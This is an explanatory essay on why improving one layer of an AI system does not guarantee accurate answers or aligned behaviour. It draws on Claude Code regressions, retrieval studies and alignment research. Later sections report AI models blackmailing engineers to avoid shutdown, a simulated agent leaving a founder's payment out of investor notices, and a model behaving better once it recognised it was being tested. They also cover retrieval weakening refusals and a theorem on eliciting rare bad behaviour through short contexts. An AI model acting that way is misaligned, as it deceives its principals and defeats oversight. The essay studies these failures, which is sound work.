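| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company restored the high default on 7 April and later called lowering it the wrong trade-off.

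The second change was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a conversation after a break. Anthropic stores recently processed text so that the model doesn't have to process it again with every request. After an hour without activity, that stored copy would be gone anyway, so the company decided to delete the older reasoning from the conversation at that point. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

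Claude could still see the conversation and its past actions, but less and less of its reasoning for them. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current task. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the text Anthropic had stored, so the system had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

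The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the new line. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

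The 3% is the only measured loss that Anthropic published, and it comes from one evaluation. The company gave no comparable figures for the lower effort setting or the missing reasoning, so its account identifies three causes but doesn't show how much each contributed to the complaints.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Someone who worked without long breaks would have noticed the lower effort but not the missing reasoning. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

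An average over all users can hide a serious fault. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 79%. Engineers would need about 25,000 sessions from before the bug and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If they knew which sessions were affected, comparing about 80 of them with about 80 unaffected ones would be enough. But they can't pick out the affected sessions until they suspect the cause.

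Anthropic's staff and its usual evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees used different versions of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug also appeared only after an hour of inactivity. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm its cause.

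Outside users looked for evidence in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Users can tell from such records that behaviour changed, but they can't restore the old settings on Anthropic's side to test which change caused this.

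Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty changes to see whether it could have caught the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is adding support for including more code as context in these reviews. It also said that more staff would use the public version, and that it would test every system prompt change on each model separately and gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality.

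## Why improving one layer does not ensure accurate answers

Anthropic tested its instruction to keep Claude Code's messages short for several weeks and saw no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later found one. Cases like this fit a general argument:

1. A correct answer usually needs several layers to work together.
2. Developers usually improve and test one layer while they hold the others fixed.
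3. Changing a layer can alter how the system uses the others.
4. Therefore, a better score for one layer does not guarantee more accurate answers from the whole system.

To ensure accurate answers, an improvement to one layer would have to work in every system that contains that layer, so one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. In Liu's comparison of 32 combinations of agent parts, memory helped an agent with no other parts but lowered the score of the full agent. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues' bound on hallucination implies that a calibrated base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Better data, retrieval and tools still usually help, often a great deal.

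*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a study of software that writes image captions, notes that "improving the outputs of components does not guarantee system improvement". In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues showed that improving one model can make the models that use its output less accurate, even after engineers retrain them. Their experiments included a system that detects cars and pedestrians.

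### How retrieval can add right and wrong answers

Suppose the shop adds retrieval to an assistant that previously answered from stored knowledge alone. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| With retrieval, when the page holds the answer (70% of questions) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| With retrieval, when it does not (30% of questions) | 15% | 60% | 25% |
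| With retrieval, all questions | 67.5% | 25% | 7.5% |

The share of right answers is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 15%, or 67.5%, and the share of wrong answers is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. Retrieval has more than doubled the share of right answers, but five more customers in every hundred now get a wrong answer.

The wrong answers increase because the assistant behaves differently when it is given a page. If it had kept answering and declining as it did without a page whenever the page lacked the answer, it would have been right 72% of the time and wrong 13%. A developer who tested the search software and the model separately could easily have predicted those better figures.

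Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores one point, a declined question scores zero, and a wrong answer loses w points, retrieval is better as long as w is below 7.5. It probably is for questions about opening hours, but perhaps not for questions about whether a battery is safe to charge. Better retrieval would also reduce wrong answers, which in this example fall back to 20% if the page contains the answer 80% of the time, and to 15% if it does so 90% of the time.

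### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google studied this problem in real models. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. A page about the shop's delivery times is relevant to a question about returns, but it is not sufficient. A sufficient context can still be false, for example if the returns page is outdated.

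The study, which appeared at a 2025 conference, included 115 difficult questions labelled by hand. The retrieved text was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
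| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model gave more wrong answers when the text was insufficient, but each question accounts for about two percentage points in those columns, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Models also gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient, and better retrieval alone would not remove those errors.

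In a comparison not shown in the table, Joren and colleagues tested the models with and without retrieval on larger sets of questions. Retrieval improved accuracy overall and made the models decline to answer less often. The share of questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini's 100% figure comes from questions whose answers change over time, which may explain why it declined them all.

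*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, reports a larger difference. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers a whole set of questions, while the second covers only those for which retrieval had failed, and those were probably harder.

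Retrieval sometimes reduces wrong answers. With Mistral 3 7B, a small model, it cut them from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Without retrieval, the model had declined only 7.6% of the questions, so there were few refusals for retrieval to turn into errors. Joren and colleagues then tried to make Mistral more cautious by training it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On another set of questions, the trained versions instead declined less often, with refusals falling from 11.8% to about 2% and wrong answers rising from 59.4% to about 75%.

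### Results from 2026

Results for newer models are more mixed. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retrieval software could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later. One of these was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the model had no way to know this, so the correct response was to say that the information was missing. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide no points.

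Without retrieval, the models correctly acknowledged the gap on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. Five retrieved passages raised this to 56.4%, which seems to contradict the earlier study. The results may differ partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro had declined everything on one set of questions, so retrieval could only make it decline less, whereas these newer models rarely declined without retrieval. Thakur and colleagues also counted only unanswerable questions, and they did not count denying that the item exists as declining.

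Adding more retrieval undid some of the benefit. With up to two more rounds of search available, the models acknowledged the gap on only 46.4% of the unanswerable questions, while accuracy on the answerable ones rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, gpt-oss-120b correctly declined a question about an unfamiliar creature after one search, but after searching further it answered with facts about a different creature. Reasoning sometimes hurt too, much as it made models invent tools in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Without retrieval, turning on thinking mode significantly reduced how often 8 of 13 models correctly declined, and increased it for none.

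Google has built a check for sufficient context into a commercial product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes software that compares the retrieved passages and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and searches again. It answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly. The evaluation supplied documents for answering those questions, so searching again helped. Google did not report how many of the remaining questions the system answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer, which the shop would need to know.

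A model can also withhold answers too often when retrieval fails. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that always put the same number of retrieved abstracts in the context. When the abstracts lacked a needed value, the model treated the question as unanswerable, even if its stored knowledge might have been enough. It gave no final answer to 162 of 199 queries and did worse overall than the same model without documents.

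### Chatbots before and after web search

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) offers evidence that web search can increase false answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero.

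The headline leaves out a third figure, the debunking rate, which must have risen from 51% to 65% because all the other responses debunked the claim. Right and wrong answers therefore both became more common, as in the shop example.

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |

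The middle column, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), shows how much the comparison depends on the month in which it ends. If it had ended in July, the rate of false claims would have risen by only two percentage points, while the debunking rate would have risen by 24. Among responses that gave an answer, 26% repeated the false claim in August 2024, 21% in July 2025 and 35% in August 2025.

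NewsGuard blames web search, which exposed the chatbots to propaganda sites and other unreliable sources. This is plausible, but the audit did not isolate the effect of web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining. A chatbot that answers more questions would probably repeat more false claims even without web access.

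A newer test had better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions in July 2026 about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, such as a claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

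The two tests used different questions and scoring, so their results can't be compared to establish a trend. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The same search tool can therefore improve answers on one subject and lead to inaccurate answers on another.

### Gains that shrink in combination

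An improvement can also help less in a full system than it does alone. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured parts of retrieval systems separately and together. The three best changes included reordering the results with a second model and adding information about the source document to each passage. Their separate gains added up to a 47% improvement in the ranking of search results, but a system with all three improved it by 17%. Some of the changes removed the same poor results. The combined system also differed in other settings, which may explain part of the shortfall.

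The pattern did not hold for another of Levy and colleagues' measures, which scored how well the retrieved text supported the answers. The separate gains predicted a 28% improvement, and the best full system improved by 32%. Interactions between pairs of parts explained less than 20% of the variation in this score, the threshold the researchers had set before the study. Gains can therefore add up when the parts do different jobs.

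Across systems, scores for search results had almost no correlation (−0.01) with scores for how well those results supported the answers. The best design for ranking results also depended on the size of the collection. The design that ranked results best among 5,000 documents fell behind a second design at 25,000, and at 200,000 the second design scored 13.7% higher.

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever, the software that finds relevant passages, on a collection of 947 AI policy documents. A common measure of retrieval quality averages 1/r over all questions, where r is the position of the first relevant passage. Training raised this score from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.75, depending on the training examples. However, the accuracy score for the system's answers fell from 0.605 to 0.580 when it used a trained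 retriever.

When a recent policy was missing from the collection, the retriever often found a related but outdated document, and the model answered confidently from that. The retriever also sometimes found similar wording from the wrong country. The drop in accuracy is small for a test of 300 questions and could be chance. After training, the first 20 results contained a smaller share of the relevant passages, so not every retrieval score had improved. The study is better evidence that a large gain in one retrieval score can fail to improve accuracy than that such a gain makes answers worse.

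Other research finds a closer link between retrieval and answer quality. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that scores for how many of the needed facts a search finds are reliable predictors of answer quality, though less so in systems that search repeatedly. In *RARE* (2026), answers were far more accurate when retrieval found all the evidence than when it missed some. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), retrieval improved average answer quality on all three sets of questions but lowered it on more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions.

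### Chains of steps

Many tasks need a series of correct steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nothing repairs a mistake, then

p(task succeeds) = pⁿ

If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. Making one step perfect raises this only to 83%, because the other 19 can still fail. The gain is much larger if the developer fixes an unusually weak step. If one step succeeds 60% of the time and the other 19 succeed 99% of the time, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and perfecting the weak step raises that to 83%.

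A layer that takes part in every step is different again. If a better model raises all 20 steps from 99% to 99.9%, the task succeeds 98% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps a system can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln s / ln p

If a model independently has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Small gains on short tests can therefore bring large gains on long tasks.

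In real tasks, the chance of getting a step right often depends on what happened in earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant 99% chance of being right on each turn would have an 86% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50% by then. They then planted mistakes in the conversation history. The more mistakes it contained, the more often the models got the next total wrong. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

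Dependence can also make success more likely than the formula predicts. If damaged records for 1% of customers caused every failure, all 20 steps would succeed for the other 99%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline rather than an established law. In one test it describes, models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. A steady error rate at each step would not produce that pattern.

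The formula's other assumption, that mistakes are final, fails when a system checks its steps and retries the failures. Suppose a check catches 90% of failed steps and never rejects a good one, and the system retries each caught failure once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%, and the 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time instead of 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that kept going through a million-step task by splitting it up, detecting errors locally and taking votes. Without correction, a system would need to average fewer than one error per million steps to have even a 50% chance of finishing such a task.

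### Whether stronger models make up for weak layers

One objection is that a good enough model will cope with poor documents, clumsy prompts and missing tools. There is evidence for this. In Mathur and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without any documents or web search, while the best retrieval system, which used a model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.605. Levy and colleagues found that a stronger model improved their simplest retrieval system far more than their most elaborate one, so the stronger model partly replaced the elaborate system's extra software.

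Models have not improved as clearly at noticing missing information. Among the 20 open-weight models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60), but size was not significantly related to how often they correctly declined to answer. Across all 27 models, newer ones were no better at declining correctly. The largest proprietary models might do better.

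If the shop recorded a new returns limit only in an internal email, no model can work it out from stored knowledge or reasoning. A strong model might notice that the page is old and advise the customer to confirm the limit with staff, which would avoid a wrong answer without supplying the right one. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that every layer has to be good, because a strong model needs little help with many questions, and its errors may be rare enough that the shop doesn't need a guarantee.

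### Answers that a program can check

Mathematical proof offers a better objection, because there one layer can guarantee correctness. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, even if the model that wrote the proof was unreliable and its training data, prompt and reasoning trace were all poor.

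A checker works by blocking wrong answers:

p(wrong answer gets through) = p(model is wrong) × p(checker accepts | model is wrong)

For a sound proof checker, the last term is zero, so the system can generate attempts until one passes. If a model finds a proof in 5% of independent attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. A majority vote would be useless here because most attempts are wrong.

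The checker does not guarantee that the model will find a proof, or that the formal statement is the one the user meant. Suppose a user asks for a proof that every odd number between 10 and 50 is prime, which is false because 15 is not prime. If the model drops a zero and writes "greater than 10 and less than 5", no number meets the condition, so the statement is trivially true and the checker accepts a proof of it. Conventions can cause subtler mismatches. For example, Lean's main mathematics library defines division by zero as zero, so a formula containing a fraction may not mean quite what a mathematician would expect. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question and that the model's English summary matches the formal statement.

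Software tests give a weaker guarantee because they try only some inputs. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study of successful solutions to SWE-bench problems. About 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak to establish whether a solution was correct. If a model writes a wrong program 40% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and a fifth of the wrong ones, about 12% of the programs that pass will be wrong.

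The shop could have a program check part of its assistant's answer. A few lines of code can use the purchase date and the return limit to determine whether a return is still in time, and the harness can block any reply that contradicts the result. If the customer bought the item 40 days ago and the limit is 60 days, the code will always allow the return. It will also allow the return if the 60-day limit came from an outdated page, and the customer will get a wrong answer.

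## Why improving one layer does not ensure aligned behaviour

An answer based on an outdated returns page is false, but it breaks none of the shop's rules. Improving one layer does not guarantee that the assistant will keep to those rules either:

1. Developers can train and test a model's conduct in only a limited range of situations.
2. Prompts, documents, tools and long conversations create situations outside that range.
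3. The model's conduct there depends on how its training generalises.
4. Therefore, good conduct in the tested situations does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

Training sometimes generalises in ways nobody intended. Fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave maliciously on other subjects, and a reward used to train one personality made a model's other personalities talk about goblins too. Training can also generalise well, so models do not necessarily misbehave in every new situation.

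Unfamiliar situations can matter a lot even if they are rare. Suppose 95% of the requests to the shop's assistant resemble its training, and the assistant breaks a rule in 0.1% of them. In the other 5% of requests, it breaks a rule 20% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. If the assistant never broke a rule on the familiar requests, the overall rate would fall only to 1.0%.

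### Why accuracy cannot stand in for alignment

A more capable system can carry out a wrong instruction more effectively:

p(harm) = p(system attempts the harmful task) × p(it succeeds | it attempts)

A more capable assistant can refuse harmful requests more often and still cause more harm. Suppose some customers ask for a refund on somebody else's order. A weak assistant agrees to 5% of these requests but completes only 20% of the refunds it agrees to, so 1% of the requests succeed. A stronger one agrees to only 3% but completes 90% of them, so 2.7% succeed.

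*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a start-up. The founder asked it to tell investors that $180,000 was left to distribute. GPT-5.5 checked all 11 investors' names against the company's records and sent each a notice. The files also contained a $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until the figure was approved.

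When an investor questioned the amount, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that left out the payment. It later removed the payment from the list of assets because the founder called the entry outdated. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. Until then, it had done most of its tasks competently and would have scored well on a test of finding files and sending the right emails. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send the notice.

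Greater capability helps when a model misbehaves because it misunderstands a rule, but a model may still break a rule it understands. A model can't follow the shop's rule about confirming email addresses without understanding it, and following the instruction hierarchy also takes some skill.

### Why Claude's chat training left gaps

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to prevent it.

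They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills. The third was that the conduct training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on its pretraining prior, which is how it would tend to continue a text based on pretraining alone. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the conduct training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act by itself.

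On this account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. Many science fiction stories in the pretraining data feature badly behaved AIs. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the explanation and suggests that the model's training to behave well was partly tied to the character called Claude. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness also reduced the misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that this kind of training had caused it.

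### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on cases that resembled the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. This training had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an added system prompt that encouraged ethical thinking, and removed that prompt before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice.

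They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
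| Test-like cases, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like cases with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice matched the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Unfamiliar subject matter was not enough to produce this effect, and the quality of the responses also mattered a great deal. To create the advice, Claude wrote responses and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the responses with reasons may also have differed from the plainer ones in other ways. These reasons were explanations in the reply itself, since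 the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

In a variation that was almost the reverse of inoculation prompting, the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misconduct further, probably because a good response is so unlikely after such an instruction that training has to change the weights more.

### A good test score can mislead

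Training on test-like cases reduced misconduct on the tests but did not improve results in automated audits for misconduct in other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on cases similar to the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

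Recognising a test can also improve a model's score. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had also become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers weakened this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Good behaviour on a test that the model recognises may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

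### Changing what the model expects of an AI

If the pretraining prior was part of the problem, changing it should help. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved admirably. The stories did not mention blackmail or copy the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures cover only blackmail, so they can't be compared with the averages in the table.) The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

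More varied chat training also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing harmlessness exercises, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model's scores on the misconduct tests improved slightly faster than with the original exercises, even though it never needed the tools.

Some of the training changed what the models could state about Claude more than how they described themselves. A model gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. This gap remained in Opus 4.5.

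Anthropic has applied these methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat that score as a guarantee of aligned behaviour. Most of their experiments used small or medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why the methods work. They also don't expect the methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

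### How retrieval can weaken refusals

Adding retrieval can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models with and without access to Wikipedia or web search. As expected, retrieval improved factual answers. Llama 3.2 3B's average quality score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on questions based on Wikipedia. But the models also refused fewer harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for one of the study's two sets of harmful requests.

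| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The 95% interval for each figure extends 6 to 12 percentage points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Safety instructions restored most of the lost refusals in three models but made no clear difference in Qwen and Mistral.

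Llama scored lower on safety with retrieved documents than without them, even after Yu and colleagues improved its search software to find 49.7% of the needed documents instead of 16.8%. The better search raised safety scores slightly in some tests. A single retrieved document was enough to cause most of the decline. On harmless requests, retrieval made no significant difference.

The paper's abstract also reports that models with retrieval often behaved less safely than versions without retrieval whose refusal training had been removed. This was true in some of the bias tests, but on the harmful requests in the table, Gemma without refusal training refused only 24%, far fewer than Gemma with retrieval. Adding retrieval also meant adding a harness with its own instructions to search and answer, so the documents may not have caused the whole decline in safety.

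In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled for this better by fixing which page each model received. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and rated how far each page opposed or supported the requested act. GPT-4o then scored the models' responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harmfulness score |
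|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page on another subject | 1.72 |
| Relevant page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant page supporting the act | 2.91 |

Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the score by an average of 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. This does not mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

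Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page about a harmful subject leads the model to use related knowledge from its weights, whatever the page's attitude to the subject. The harmful details in the responses were often absent from the warning page, which supports this explanation. Pages on other subjects did not raise the score, so the relevance that makes retrieval useful also seems to cause the harm. The warning pages may have differed from the others in length, source or other respects, so comparisons between kinds of page are less certain than the comparison with no page.

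The eight main models were small and open, with 3 to 32 billion weights. In six proprietary or larger models, warning pages also raised the score, but usually by much less. Claude Sonnet's score rose by 0.07 from 1.00, the lowest possible, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 0.61. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unclear.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

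These experiments found particular contexts that weakened a model's alignment. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, such a context must exist for any behaviour that training makes rare but not impossible. They write the model's probabilities as a mixture:

p(text) = α × p_bad(text) + (1 − α) × p_good(text)

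Here p_bad describes a badly behaved part of the model and p_good a well-behaved part, and α is the bad part's share before any prompt. Alignment training makes α small. But the context changes the shares, much as example replies in rhyme raised the odds of a rhyming answer. If each sentence of context favours the bad part by an average of β on a logarithmic scale, then after n sentences

odds of the bad part ≈ α / (1 − α) × exp(βn)

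Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated. The bad part's share is then about 2% after two such sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. The number of sentences the theorem requires is

n = (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the bad part's limit, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε at 0.01, this gives about four sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

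The same paper considers two common safeguards. Choosing the best of 100 sampled answers adds less than one sentence to the text a user needs to elicit bad behaviour when β is 5. A standing prompt that encourages good behaviour adds more, in proportion to its own length, but some longer context can still overcome it. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for its well-behaved part, so a user needs more text than in a single prompt.

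### Whether the theorem's assumptions hold

Dividing a model's probabilities into two parts assumes very little, because any set of probabilities can be divided in many ways. The stronger assumption is that one part behaves badly after every possible context, and that text typical of this bad part keeps raising its weight relative to the good part. A language model gives almost every sentence some probability, but this alone does not satisfy the stronger assumption. For example, a model that writes an insult once in a million replies and always apologises in the next sentence may have no part that is consistently insulting.

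Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an unwanted behaviour and used it in place of the bad part. As the context grew longer, the original chat model behaved more like the copy, roughly as the theory predicted. The behaviours they tested, such as opposition to immigration, are much milder than the ones developers train hardest against, and the model dates from 2023.

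Assuming a constant β may also be too simple. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, evidence in the context grew more slowly than the number of examples. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where β shrinks gradually as the context gets longer, so the result still holds with slower growth but requires more text, which could be more than a context window holds.

The theorem also assumes fixed weights and applies only to what the model writes. It does not cover a filter that blocks every harmful answer, or payment software that rejects unauthorised refunds. The proof does not show that an ordinary customer would ever write the kind of context it describes, and the theorem matters most when somebody is actively looking for one.

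Training may affect both numbers in the formula. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, β was about five times larger for the aligned chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that alignment training might make a behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right context.

### Whether well-taught principles carry over

The best objection to the claim that improving one layer does not ensure aligned behaviour is that models might generalize from the reasons behind rules. People who understand why a rule exists can often apply it to cases its author never imagined. If models can do the same, developers don't need to cover every situation, and good conduct in a few might be strong evidence about the rest. Anthropic's experiment with ethical advice is good evidence for this objection, because training a model in chats about other people's dilemmas improved its behaviour when it had tools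 and faced a dilemma itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

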